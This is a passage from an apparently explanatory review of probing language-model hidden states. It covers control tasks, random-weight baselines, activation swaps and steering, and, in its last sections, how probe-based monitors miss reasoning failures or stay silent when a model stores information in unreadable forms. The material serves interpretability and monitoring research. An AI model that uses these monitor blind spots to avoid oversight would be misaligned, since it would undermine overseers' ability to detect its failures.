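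This calculation means that linear separability alone isn't evidence of learning, though it doesn't predict a low error in the real sweep, where the prompts also contain the numbers from two worked examples. The sweep is better evidence, because the same kind of probe, with the same examples and target, does much worse on Llama's early layers than on layer 17. The layers in between must therefore make the numbers easier to decode. The transformer probe doesn't provide this evidence, because it does best almost at the input.

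### Arbitrary labels and selectivity

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels across examples. This breaks every link between hidden state and label, so accuracy on unseen examples should fall to chance, and a higher score suggests a leak between training and test data. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes for information about a text's authorship, shuffles labels only among texts from the same source and tests the probe on sources left out of training, so the probe can't score well merely by recognising a source from its training data.

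In Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). No language model has learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on the first layer of ELMo, the language model that Voita and Titov also used:

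| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gains 0.1 points on the real tags but is far better at memorising random ones. Cutting it to 10 units restores much of the selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random tags, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the usual way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

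Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the identity of the word is easier to access in the first layer, which would help a probe with both the linguistic task and the control task.

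For the arithmetic probes, a matching control would assign each number from 0 to 999 a random partner and train the probe to output the partner's digits. The number 842 might become 317 wherever it appears. With 1,000 training questions, the probe could only guess the partners of the 13.5% or so of numbers that it never met. Its accuracy per digit could therefore be at most about

$$0.865 + 0.135 \times 0.1 \approx 88\%$$

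The transformer probe read 98.9% of the real digits correctly, so its selectivity would be at least 11 points however well it memorised. In the main study's 20,000 questions, each number occurs about 40 times, so a probe that memorised perfectly could get every digit right. The linear probe's selectivity is therefore unknown until someone runs the control.

Low selectivity would be hard to interpret. If the last token's state linearly encodes the identity of both numbers, a linear probe can learn any table of digits for them, because there are only 2,000 number-slot pairings and the state has 4,096 dimensions. The probe would then succeed on the control task because the hidden state contains the numbers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a similar problem. Its method scored 74.5% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones, which would make it the least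 selective probe in the comparison. Other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that hidden states can't encode the answers to a control task. A state that identifies the word does encode them, since the word determines its random tag.

Pimentel and colleagues object that the real task and the control task require different skills. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best on the control by memorising each word's tag and ignoring context.

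High selectivity is weaker evidence that the hidden states encode a property than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. The survey treats only low selectivity as inconclusive. But a real rule usually takes fewer examples to learn than a random table, so training on less data can raise selectivity without any change in the hidden states, as Hewitt and Liang found for parts of speech. Training on Dhanraj's 1,000 questions would have the same effect. Control tasks detect memorised labels, but they would not detect a transformer probe that finds the two numbers and sorts them into slots by itself, because it would do so in both the real task and the control.

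This control requires several random tables, because the result varies from one table to the next. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) measures each result against the spread of its control, because two kinds of random control differed more in spread than in average.

### Starting vectors and random weights

A probe trained on the model's input shows how much of the content was available before the model processed the text. *Represented but misread* uses four such baselines. Three are classifiers, one trained on short character sequences, one on words and word pairs, and one on 14 surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation. The fourth is a probe on the average of the tokens' starting vectors. If any of these does as well as a probe on a deep layer, the result doesn't show that the model's layers contributed anything.

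A linear probe on the last token's starting vector can't distinguish between questions, because that vector is the same in every question. For the transformer probe, the fair baseline uses the starting vectors with position vectors added. Without position vectors, the baseline would lack the order of the numbers, and layer 2 would look impressive by comparison. If this baseline probe also misread only about 1% of digits, Llama's first two layers would have contributed nothing to the decoding except the order of the tokens.

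Another baseline keeps the architecture but replaces the trained weights with random ones. Li and colleagues used it in their Othello study. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns it into a significance test. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish.) The researcher trains the same probe on $B$ randomised copies of the model and counts the number $k$ that score at least as well as the real model. The p-value is

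$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 20 copies, none of them as good as the real model, this gives 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applies the test to three kinds of content, with 100 randomised copies each time. In the first experiment, linear probes predicted whether film reviews were positive from BERT's averaged hidden states. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the randomised copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable from those of the copies.

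The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia 160M, a small language model. The randomised copies of the model kept its trained starting vectors. These vectors explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and the output of the last random layer still explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the last layer. If the trained layers had been compared only with guessing, they would have appeared to produce structure that was mostly in the starting vectors already.

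A layer that fails this test may still contain the information, as the paper notes for parts of speech. Failing only means that training the layers didn't make the information detectably easier for this probe to read.

Other recent work also finds that random networks score above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three language models for single coordinates, or small sets of them, that indicate a particular feature. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, untrained versions scored between 0.60 and 0.68 and trained models between 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between starting vectors that survive the random layers. It used only one random seed per model, so it doesn't show how much the scores vary between seeds. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) scored features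 found by sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into many rarely active parts. The gap between random and trained models was narrower for Pythia 6.9B than for Pythia 70M. Although this method differs from probing, the result is a reason to run the baseline on a random network of the same size as the model under study.

For Llama, the more informative version keeps the trained starting vectors and randomises the 32 layers. The transformer probe would probably still do well after two random layers. If so, its low error at layer 2 would be almost no evidence of what those layers learned. For the linear probe, a much higher error after 17 random layers than at the real layer 17 would support Dhanraj's claim that Llama learned to keep the operands separate. The researcher should rescale the hidden states in both cases, since random layers can produce vectors of a very different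 length.

### New numbers, combinations and wordings

The eight trained operations allow 8 million possible questions, so only about one in 400 randomly drawn test questions would repeat one of 20,000 training questions. But nearly every number in the test set also occurs in training. To test whether the probe has memorised individual numbers, a researcher could keep 200 of the 1,000 numbers out of training and use them only in the test set. If the digit error on these numbers were close to the error on familiar ones, that would show that the probe uses features common to many numbers.

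The training set must still contain every digit in every place, because a linear probe can't output a digit it wasn't trained on in that place. For a stricter test of combinations, the researcher can instead leave out certain pairings, such as every modulo question whose first number begins with 8, while keeping other modulo questions and other types of question whose first number begins with 8.

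Dhanraj tested both probes on addition and integer division, which they had not seen in training. The linear probe decoded the operands of these operations less accurately than those of most others, while the transformer probe showed little difference. This may be because what Llama moves to the last token depends on the operation, while each number's own token holds its digits regardless. If so, the linear probe would be more informative about Llama's processing, despite its lower accuracy. However, the linear probe also did badly on square modulo, which was in its training data, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

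The main study also tested the linear probe on non-mathematical questions on seven topics, including philosophy and history. None got an operation score above 0.8, the level at which the system intervenes. A harder test would use sentences that contain two numbers but no calculation, such as "The museum has 842 paintings and 910 drawings."

New wordings test whether the probe depends on a template. The most useful ones put the operands in the opposite order. Suppose a researcher trains the probe on integer division with questions like "What is 842 divided by 12?" and tests it on "How many times does 12 go into 842?" Llama answered 95.2% of the integer-division questions in the main study correctly by itself, so it can probably tell which number is which here too. There are three possible results:

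- The probe puts 842 in the first slot. The hidden states then encode the number's role in the calculation, in a form that carries over to the new wording.
- The probe puts 12 in the first slot. It has learned to follow the order of the text.
- The digits are wrong in both slots. The wording has confused the probe, and the test shows nothing about roles.

The second result seems the most likely at layer 2. Repeating the test at every layer might show where Llama starts to represent the roles. A swap in a deep layer would be weaker evidence, because the training questions never favored role over order, and the probe might follow the order even where both were available.

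### Swapping the meanings of the operations

Operands are a poor test of whether a model has computed something, because they are written in the prompt. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard probed for richer content, the states of running programs. They changed the meanings of the program's symbols and measured whether a new probe did as well as the original. If the probe were working out the program states from the text by itself, the new meanings should be no harder for it than the real ones.

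An arithmetic version could use the four operations Llama does best: addition, integer division, greatest common divisor and modulo. One probe learns to decode the true answer from the hidden states. Another learns to decode the answer when the operation names are reassigned, so that "plus" means modulo, "mod" means greatest common divisor, and so on. Both probes have to learn the same four functions of the same numbers, with only the names changed. If the probes did the arithmetic themselves, the two tasks should be equally hard. A clearly lower error for the true meanings would have to come from computation that Llama had already done.

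This control is useless for the operands, which are the same under both sets of rules, and renaming the operations only changes the label the probe has to give. It would be most informative in the deeper layers, where the answer should appear. At layer 2, the two probes should have about the same error.

### Conditioning on the starting vectors

A baseline and a deep layer may hold different parts of the content, so comparing their scores can miss what the layer adds. In 2021, Hewitt and colleagues proposed measuring the addition directly with the usable information of Xu and colleagues. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises the idea as measuring what a representation adds beyond a baseline for a specified family of predictors. If $H_0$ is the starting vectors and $H_n$ the hidden states after $n$ layers, the quantity is

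$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H_n \to Y \mid H_0) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid H_0) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid H_0, H_n)$$

To estimate how much information layer $n$ adds beyond the starting vectors, a researcher trains one probe on the starting vectors and another on the starting vectors joined to the layer's states, then subtracts the second probe's average log loss on held-out data from the first's. Suppose the starting vectors, with positions added, leave 0.05 bits of uncertainty about a digit, and adding layer 2 reduces this to 0.04. Layer 2 then contributes 0.01 of the 3.3 bits in a random digit.

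With a transformer probe, the gain for the operands should be close to zero at every layer, because the baseline already predicts them almost fully. For the linear probe on the last token, the gain depends on the baseline. That token's own starting vector contains no information about the operands, so everything the probe decodes at layer 17 would count as gain. Conditioning on the starting vectors of the two numbers would remove nearly all of that gain, even though Llama moved the numbers to the last token. The baseline therefore has to be chosen to fit the claim being tested.

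### Simple probes or the best probe

Researchers have long disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. Some favour simple probes because they want to find information that is easy to access, and worry that a complex probe will learn the task itself. Others reply that useful content may be stored nonlinearly, as disc colours are in a model trained on Othello. Pimentel and colleagues go further and advise using the best probe available, which suits their aim of estimating mutual information. They still agree with Hewitt and Liang that probing needs controlled baselines.

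An equation from Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), which *Probe with Participation Trophies* also summarises, makes the disagreement easier to see. A probe's average surprise has three parts:

$$\text{surprise} = H(Y) - I(Y;H) + \text{the probe's own error}$$

The last term is the extra surprise caused by the difference between the probe's probabilities and the true ones given the hidden states. If $H$ contains the states of every token, it determines the operands, so the first two terms cancel and only the probe's error is left. A perfect probe would then score zero at every layer, and its scores would show no difference between layers. All the differences in a sweep with a transformer probe therefore come from how well that particular probe decodes each layer. The simple probe is the better choice for learning about layers, while the best probe is suited to engineering or to showing that content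 is present at all.

*Hyperdimensional Probe* claims to ease the conflict by training the probe to predict a symbolic vector instead of the labels. This seems to offer little protection against the probe solving the task itself, because fixed queries turn the vector back into labels. A probe that has learned to solve the task can therefore output its solution in either form.

Shrinking the probe until its error rises, as Hewitt and Liang did, is a more promising compromise. The arithmetic target has 61 directions, so the transformer probe's width could fall from 512 to 64. With one layer and a feed-forward network 256 wide, it would have about 440,000 weights instead of 9.4 million. If it still read 99% of digits at layer 2, memorisation would be a less likely explanation. But sorting two numbers by their order in the text takes very little capacity, so even this probe might do its own parsing,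 which only a change in the questions can rule out.

### Controls in the arithmetic studies

Dhanraj's thesis covers both the linear and the transformer probe. Its controls mostly test whether the probes work on new questions, and they don't show how much of the decoding is due to Llama rather than the probes. For the layer 2 result, the two most useful additional controls would be the starting vectors with positions added and the wordings with reversed operands. For layer 17, the most useful would be a Llama with random weights.

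| Control | In the thesis |
|---|---|
| Unseen questions | Yes, for both probes |
| Unseen operations | Yes, for both probes |
| Non-mathematical questions | Yes, for the linear probe |
| Several wordings | Yes, but with no report of a wording reserved for testing |
| Unseen numbers | No separate test |
| Operands in reverse order | Not reported |
| Arbitrary labels | Not reported |
| Starting vectors as a baseline | No separate comparison |
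| Random weights | Not reported |
| Conditioning on the starting vectors | Not reported |
| Swapped meanings | Not reported |

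## Checking whether the model uses what the probe decodes

Even when good controls show that the model's own processing put some content in a hidden state, the later layers may not use it. A probe and the rest of the model apply different weights to the same vector. To test for use, a researcher changes the hidden state while the model runs and checks whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Swaps and edits

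Suppose a hidden state holds the digit 8 in two coordinates, $h = (8, 8)$, and the later layers use only the first. Probes with weights $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both perfectly accurate, so their accuracy doesn't show which coordinate the model uses. Intervening on the hidden state does, because changing the first coordinate to 3 changes the model's answer, while changing the second has no effect.

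The simplest intervention copies a hidden state from a run on one prompt, called the donor, into a run on a second prompt. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) does this with school maths problems, copying the state at one token of a written-out solution into the last token of the second run. The model and the second prompt stay the same, so any change in the answer comes from the copied state. But a whole hidden state contains much more than the content a probe decodes. After the last layer, copying the last token's state always transfers the donor's prediction, because the model computes its output from that state alone.

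A finer intervention edits only the decoded part. If a linear probe with weights $w$ predicts a digit as a number, the smallest edit that changes the prediction to $d'$ is

$$h' = h + \frac{d' - w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

This change may differ from the one a different digit would cause. Suppose $h = (d + n,\ n)$, where $d$ is the digit and $n$ is unrelated variation. The probe $(1, -1)$ gives $d$ exactly because subtracting the second coordinate cancels $n$. A new digit would change only the first coordinate, but the formula changes both. Adding the difference between the average states for the two digits avoids this problem.

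An edit can also fail because it is incomplete. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) separates two parts of the hidden state in a model that gives two-digit answers: a "readout" part and a "latent" part organised by the number's identity. The latent part affects the answer, mainly the second digit, but replacing it alone with a donor's produced the donor's full answer in only 3.2% to 6.4% of cases. Replacing only the readout part set the first digit with a probability of 94.7% but left the second digit unresolved. When the readout part came from a run with the answer 52 and the latent part from one with the answer 67, the model typically wrote 57. Over all such pairs, it produced the mixed answer in 51.6% of cases, compared with 7.5% when only the readout part was replaced. A test that counted only complete answers would have missed the latent part's effect.

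### Writing Python's answer into Llama

The full system that Dhanraj and Eliasmith built around their linear probe is itself an intervention. It works in four steps:

1. The probe decodes the question from the last token's hidden state at layer 17.
2. If the operation is familiar, a Python function computes the answer.
3. The system writes the answer as a symbolic vector $a$, and the injection map $G$ converts this into a vector of 4,096 numbers.
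4. The system mixes the result half and half with the original state, $h' = \tfrac{1}{2}h + \tfrac{1}{2}Ga$, and Llama's remaining layers run as usual.

They had trained $G$ on hidden states that describe questions, but the system has to write an answer. So they fine-tuned $G$ for one pass through the data to raise the probability Llama assigns to the correct answer.

They compared the system with Llama alone, with Llama prompted to reason step by step, and with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small added module. Their LoRA module had as many trainable weights as the probe and injection map together, but no Python code. The table gives the share of correct answers. The system normally leaves addition and integer division to Llama.

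| Operation | Llama alone | With the system | Step by step | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo | 53.5% | 98.7% | 69.7% | 51.5% |
| Multiplication | 1.1% | 95.6% | 25.3% | 4.5% |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.6% | 94.2% | 93.2% | 74.5% |
| Least common multiple | 2.5% | 87.3% | 10.8% | 2.0% |
| Square modulo | 7.0% | 58.9% | 32.7% | 5.5% |
| Bitwise AND | 2.7% | 91.2% | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| Bitwise XOR | 6.7% | 99.4% | 1.1% | 8.0% |
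| Bitwise OR | 4.4% | 97.6% | 7.8% | 10.5% |
| Addition | 100.0% | 98.2% | 78.8% | 46.5% |
| Integer division | 95.2% | 97.4% | 94.3% | 72.0% |

The abstract's figure of "15.4 times more problems correctly solved" than with the step-by-step prompt and LoRA is an average of ratios, and it is large mainly because a few baseline scores are very low. On bitwise XOR, for example, the system's score is 90 times that of the step-by-step prompt. Averaged over the eight trained operations, the system answers 90% of questions correctly, about three times as many as the step-by-step prompt and four times as many as LoRA.

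The multiplication result shows that the probe reads the operands accurately. The system scored 95.6%, as expected from the probe's digit errors alone. With roughly 200 test questions per operation, a match this close is partly luck, but few failures can have come from writing the answer.

The result also shows that Llama's state at layer 17 can be steered by fairly simple means. The injection map is linear, so if the answer vector has the same structure as the operand vectors, $Ga$ is always a sum of three vectors, one for each digit. In that case, the three vectors come from a set of only 30, and their sums are enough to select the right token from a thousand numbers in most questions.

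This experiment doesn't test whether Llama itself computes with the operands, because Python does the calculation and the fine-tuning rewards $G$ for any vector that leads to the right answer. On its own, Llama answers 1.1% of the multiplication questions correctly, although both operands are almost always readable at layer 17. Monitoring the decoded operands would therefore not reveal that nearly every product was incorrect.

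Square modulo is harder to explain. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suggest that it is difficult to steer with one injection map because it needs two steps of reasoning. But the map receives only the answer, so it writes the same vector for 58 whichever operation produced it. The differences between operations must come either from misread operands or from the rest of Llama's computation, which still has half of the original state and the unchanged states of all earlier tokens. Replacing the half-and-half mix with normalisation gave a similar score of 56.1%. In the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, the system reached 83% on square modulo, so the operation isn't always hard to steer. Recording Python's answer before the injection would show how many failures came from reading the hidden state and how many from writing to it.

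### Changing an operand instead of the answer

A direct test of use would edit one operand and leave the calculation to Llama. Addition is the best choice because Llama answers every addition question correctly by itself. For "What is 412 plus 305?", let $x$ be the symbolic vector of the question and $x'$ the same vector with 612 as the first number. The injection map, before its fine-tuning, gives the edit

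$$h' = h + G(x' - x)$$

If Llama then outputs 917 instead of 717, the layers after layer 17 must be using the edited content. The same edit with a random vector of equal length should not produce 917.

An unchanged answer would be harder to interpret. Llama might not use the decoded directions, or a later layer might copy 412 again from the number's original token. The blocking experiments on Llama 3 8B make the second explanation less likely for simple sums, because the last token needed access to earlier tokens in only two layers. Blocking this access after the edit would show which explanation is correct.

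*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) uses related interventions, changing the outputs of whole layers, attention blocks and feed-forward networks to find where operands enter the residual stream. The layers it reports for addition and subtraction range from 15 to 39, and in one subtraction experiment the first operand had only a minimal effect. Before editing an operand, a researcher should therefore find where it enters the residual stream for the specific model and operation being studied.

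### Following a path through a looped transformer

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) combined probes with swaps on a task where every intermediate step has a known answer. Their main model is a looped transformer, which runs the same block of four layers eight times, using the output of each run as the input to the next. Each prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in shuffled order, and the model has to name the node a given number of steps after a starting node. If the links lead from node 3 to 11, then 6, 2 and 9, the node four steps after 3 is 9. The training included no labels for the nodes in between.

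They trained linear probes for each node on the path, after every layer, at the token just before the answer. They used 4,000 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing, and each prompt contained five questions. A node counted as decodable if the probe's selectivity, measured against shuffled labels, was at least 50 percentage points. For four-step questions in one training run of the model, the first node became decodable after layer 8, the second after layer 11, the third after layer 15 and the answer after layer 16.

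For the swaps, they used six-step questions and a donor prompt with the same cycle but a different starting node. After a chosen iteration, they copied the donor's states into the original run at two tokens, the one before the answer and the answer's first digit, then ran the remaining iterations. In two of the three training runs they plot, every answer was the donor's when they swapped the states after the second iteration. In the third run, this happened only after the sixth iteration. An untrained model gave neither the donor's answer nor the original one. When they copied only the state at the token before the answer, the first digit changed, but the second digit of a two-digit answer became the donor's in fewer than a tenth of cases.

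These swaps show that the copied states determine the answer, but they are weaker evidence that the later iterations continue from the node the probe decodes. The two prompts share a cycle, so a state that held only the donor's starting node would also lead to the donor's answer.

Sesodia and colleagues ran a harder test with a donor that had the same starting node but a different cycle. If the model continued from the current node, it would follow the donor's cycle up to the swap and the original cycle afterwards. Such answers rose above chance in only one of five runs, reaching 19% compared with a chance level of about 6%. The swaps therefore don't fully support the claim that the model uses the decoded steps for its answer. Perhaps the copied states also contain information about the donor's cycle, which conflicts with the original one. Editing only the current node within a single cycle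 would be a better test.

Two other results from the study are reasons for caution in monitoring. Nodes stayed decodable after the path had moved past them, keeping at least half of their peak score for about two more iterations, while the model's output layer gave them a probability of at most 10%. A monitor could therefore report a step that the model has already finished. Conversely, one run of a model with a two-layer block and 16 iterations answered 99% of eight-step questions correctly, although nodes two to seven never became decodable. Someone monitoring this model might conclude that it had skipped the intermediate steps, when it may only have stored them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Other runs of the same design did show the steps, so a probe must be validated again whenever the model is retrained.

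### Medical errors that steering did not correct

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) examined wrong answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to medical exam questions. Liu sampled ten answers to each question and, if at least six were correct, labelled the long wrong ones "overthinking", since the model could usually answer the question.

A linear classifier on the answer's last hidden state distinguished overthinking from other failures with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing "other". It detected 34% of the overthinking cases and correctly classified 90% of the others. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was therefore about 62%, which indicates a real but weak signal. The abstract calls 71.6% the balanced accuracy, which doesn't fit these rates.

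Liu then tried to correct the failures by adding a fixed vector $v$ to the hidden states while the model wrote its answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

In the basic version, $v$ was the difference between the average states of correct and failed answers, and $\alpha$ set the strength. Other versions used the probe's weights, several layers at once, or states from the end of the prompt. None of the 29 settings reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. The version matched to each failure type changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to +2.4. A vector common to all failure types lowered it by 12.1 points.

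The edits changed between 38% and 56% of answers in three settings that Liu examined more closely. The same code also changed how often the model refused requests. Removing the overthinking direction from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect on average. Liu therefore thinks that the direction overlaps with computation needed for the answer, or is itself part of correct reasoning. Either way, the failed correction is not evidence that the model leaves this direction unused.

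A fixed vector may contain too little information, because it is the same for every question and can't specify which of the five options is correct. The arithmetic system works because it writes a different, correct answer into the model each time. Refusal is easier to steer because one general change is enough. Consistent with this, a small network whose edit depended on the hidden state did slightly better, raising accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong. Nadaf found the opposite pattern, in which function vectors steered models even where the logit lens could not decode them.

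A signal can be useful for monitoring even if it offers no way to correct the model. Liu trained another probe to predict whether an answer was correct. Keeping only the 60% of test answers that this probe rated highest raised accuracy by 5.5 points, to 72.3%. However, the probe's AUC fell from 0.716 on held-out training answers to 0.610 on the test set, where the sampling settings were different. The best of five simple uncertainty measures reached an AUC of 0.569. Asking the model to state its confidence did better, at 0.635, but the changed prompt lowered the model's accuracy by 5.7 points.

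Whether the model uses the decoded content affects how far one can trust the probe as a monitor in new situations. Content that is only a by-product can disappear while the model's behaviour stays the same. If the output depends on the content, losing it would change the output, though the content may still take a form that the probe can't read.

### Probes that miss the failing step

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, asked whether probes can identify where and why a long solution to a maths problem failed. They studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. To label each failed solution, they restarted the model from many points along it, usually eight times per point, and counted how often it reached the correct answer. In a "near miss", the model could recover from every point they tested. In a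 single-step failure, it could recover until one step and almost never afterwards. The remaining problems were too hard for the model from the start.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct had an AUC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as sentence length, had AUCs of 0.78 and 0.77 for the two models. In the larger model, the probe failed to detect 81% of single-step failures and 47% of near misses, assigning them at least a 50% probability of being correct.

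The probe's training even affected which of the two types tended to score higher. In the larger model, the first probe scored a randomly chosen single-step failure above a randomly chosen near miss with probability 0.76. For a second probe, trained partly on the restart results, the probability was 0.40. Both probes read the same layers, so a score reflects the probe's training as well as the model's state.

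Locating the failing step was harder still. Subhnil and colleagues compared a transformer probe with a rule that always chose the step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. In the smaller model, the probe came within two steps of the failing step in 46.3% of cases and the rule in 46.9%. The probe didn't beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging five probes gave a small advantage in one of two training setups.

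Subhnil and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden states may still contain information about which step fails. Their labels come from few restarts and may be noisy, and in about half of the solutions the state stored for the final step came from an earlier one. They made no interventions, so the study doesn't test whether the model uses this information. In practice, though, the probes are almost no more useful for finding the failing step than the length of the solution.

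### What it means when a monitor finds nothing

A monitor's silence is only as informative as its miss rate allows. Let $p$ be the share of cases that contain the item, $m$ the share of those that the monitor misses, and $f$ its rate of false alarms. Then

$$P(\text{item present} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that 20% of a model's solutions are single-step failures and the rest are correct. With a miss rate of 81% and no false alarms, a solution without an alarm still has a 17% chance of being such a failure. False alarms would raise this figure. About a third of the failures given to Liu's classifier were overthinking, and after a negative result the chance of overthinking is still 27%.

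The miss rate $m$ has to be measured on cases known to contain the item, separately for each kind. The probe with an AUC of 0.81 looks respectable on average but misses four out of five single-step failures. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms on correct solutions. Without known cases, $m$ is unknown, and a negative result gives little reason to believe that the item is absent.
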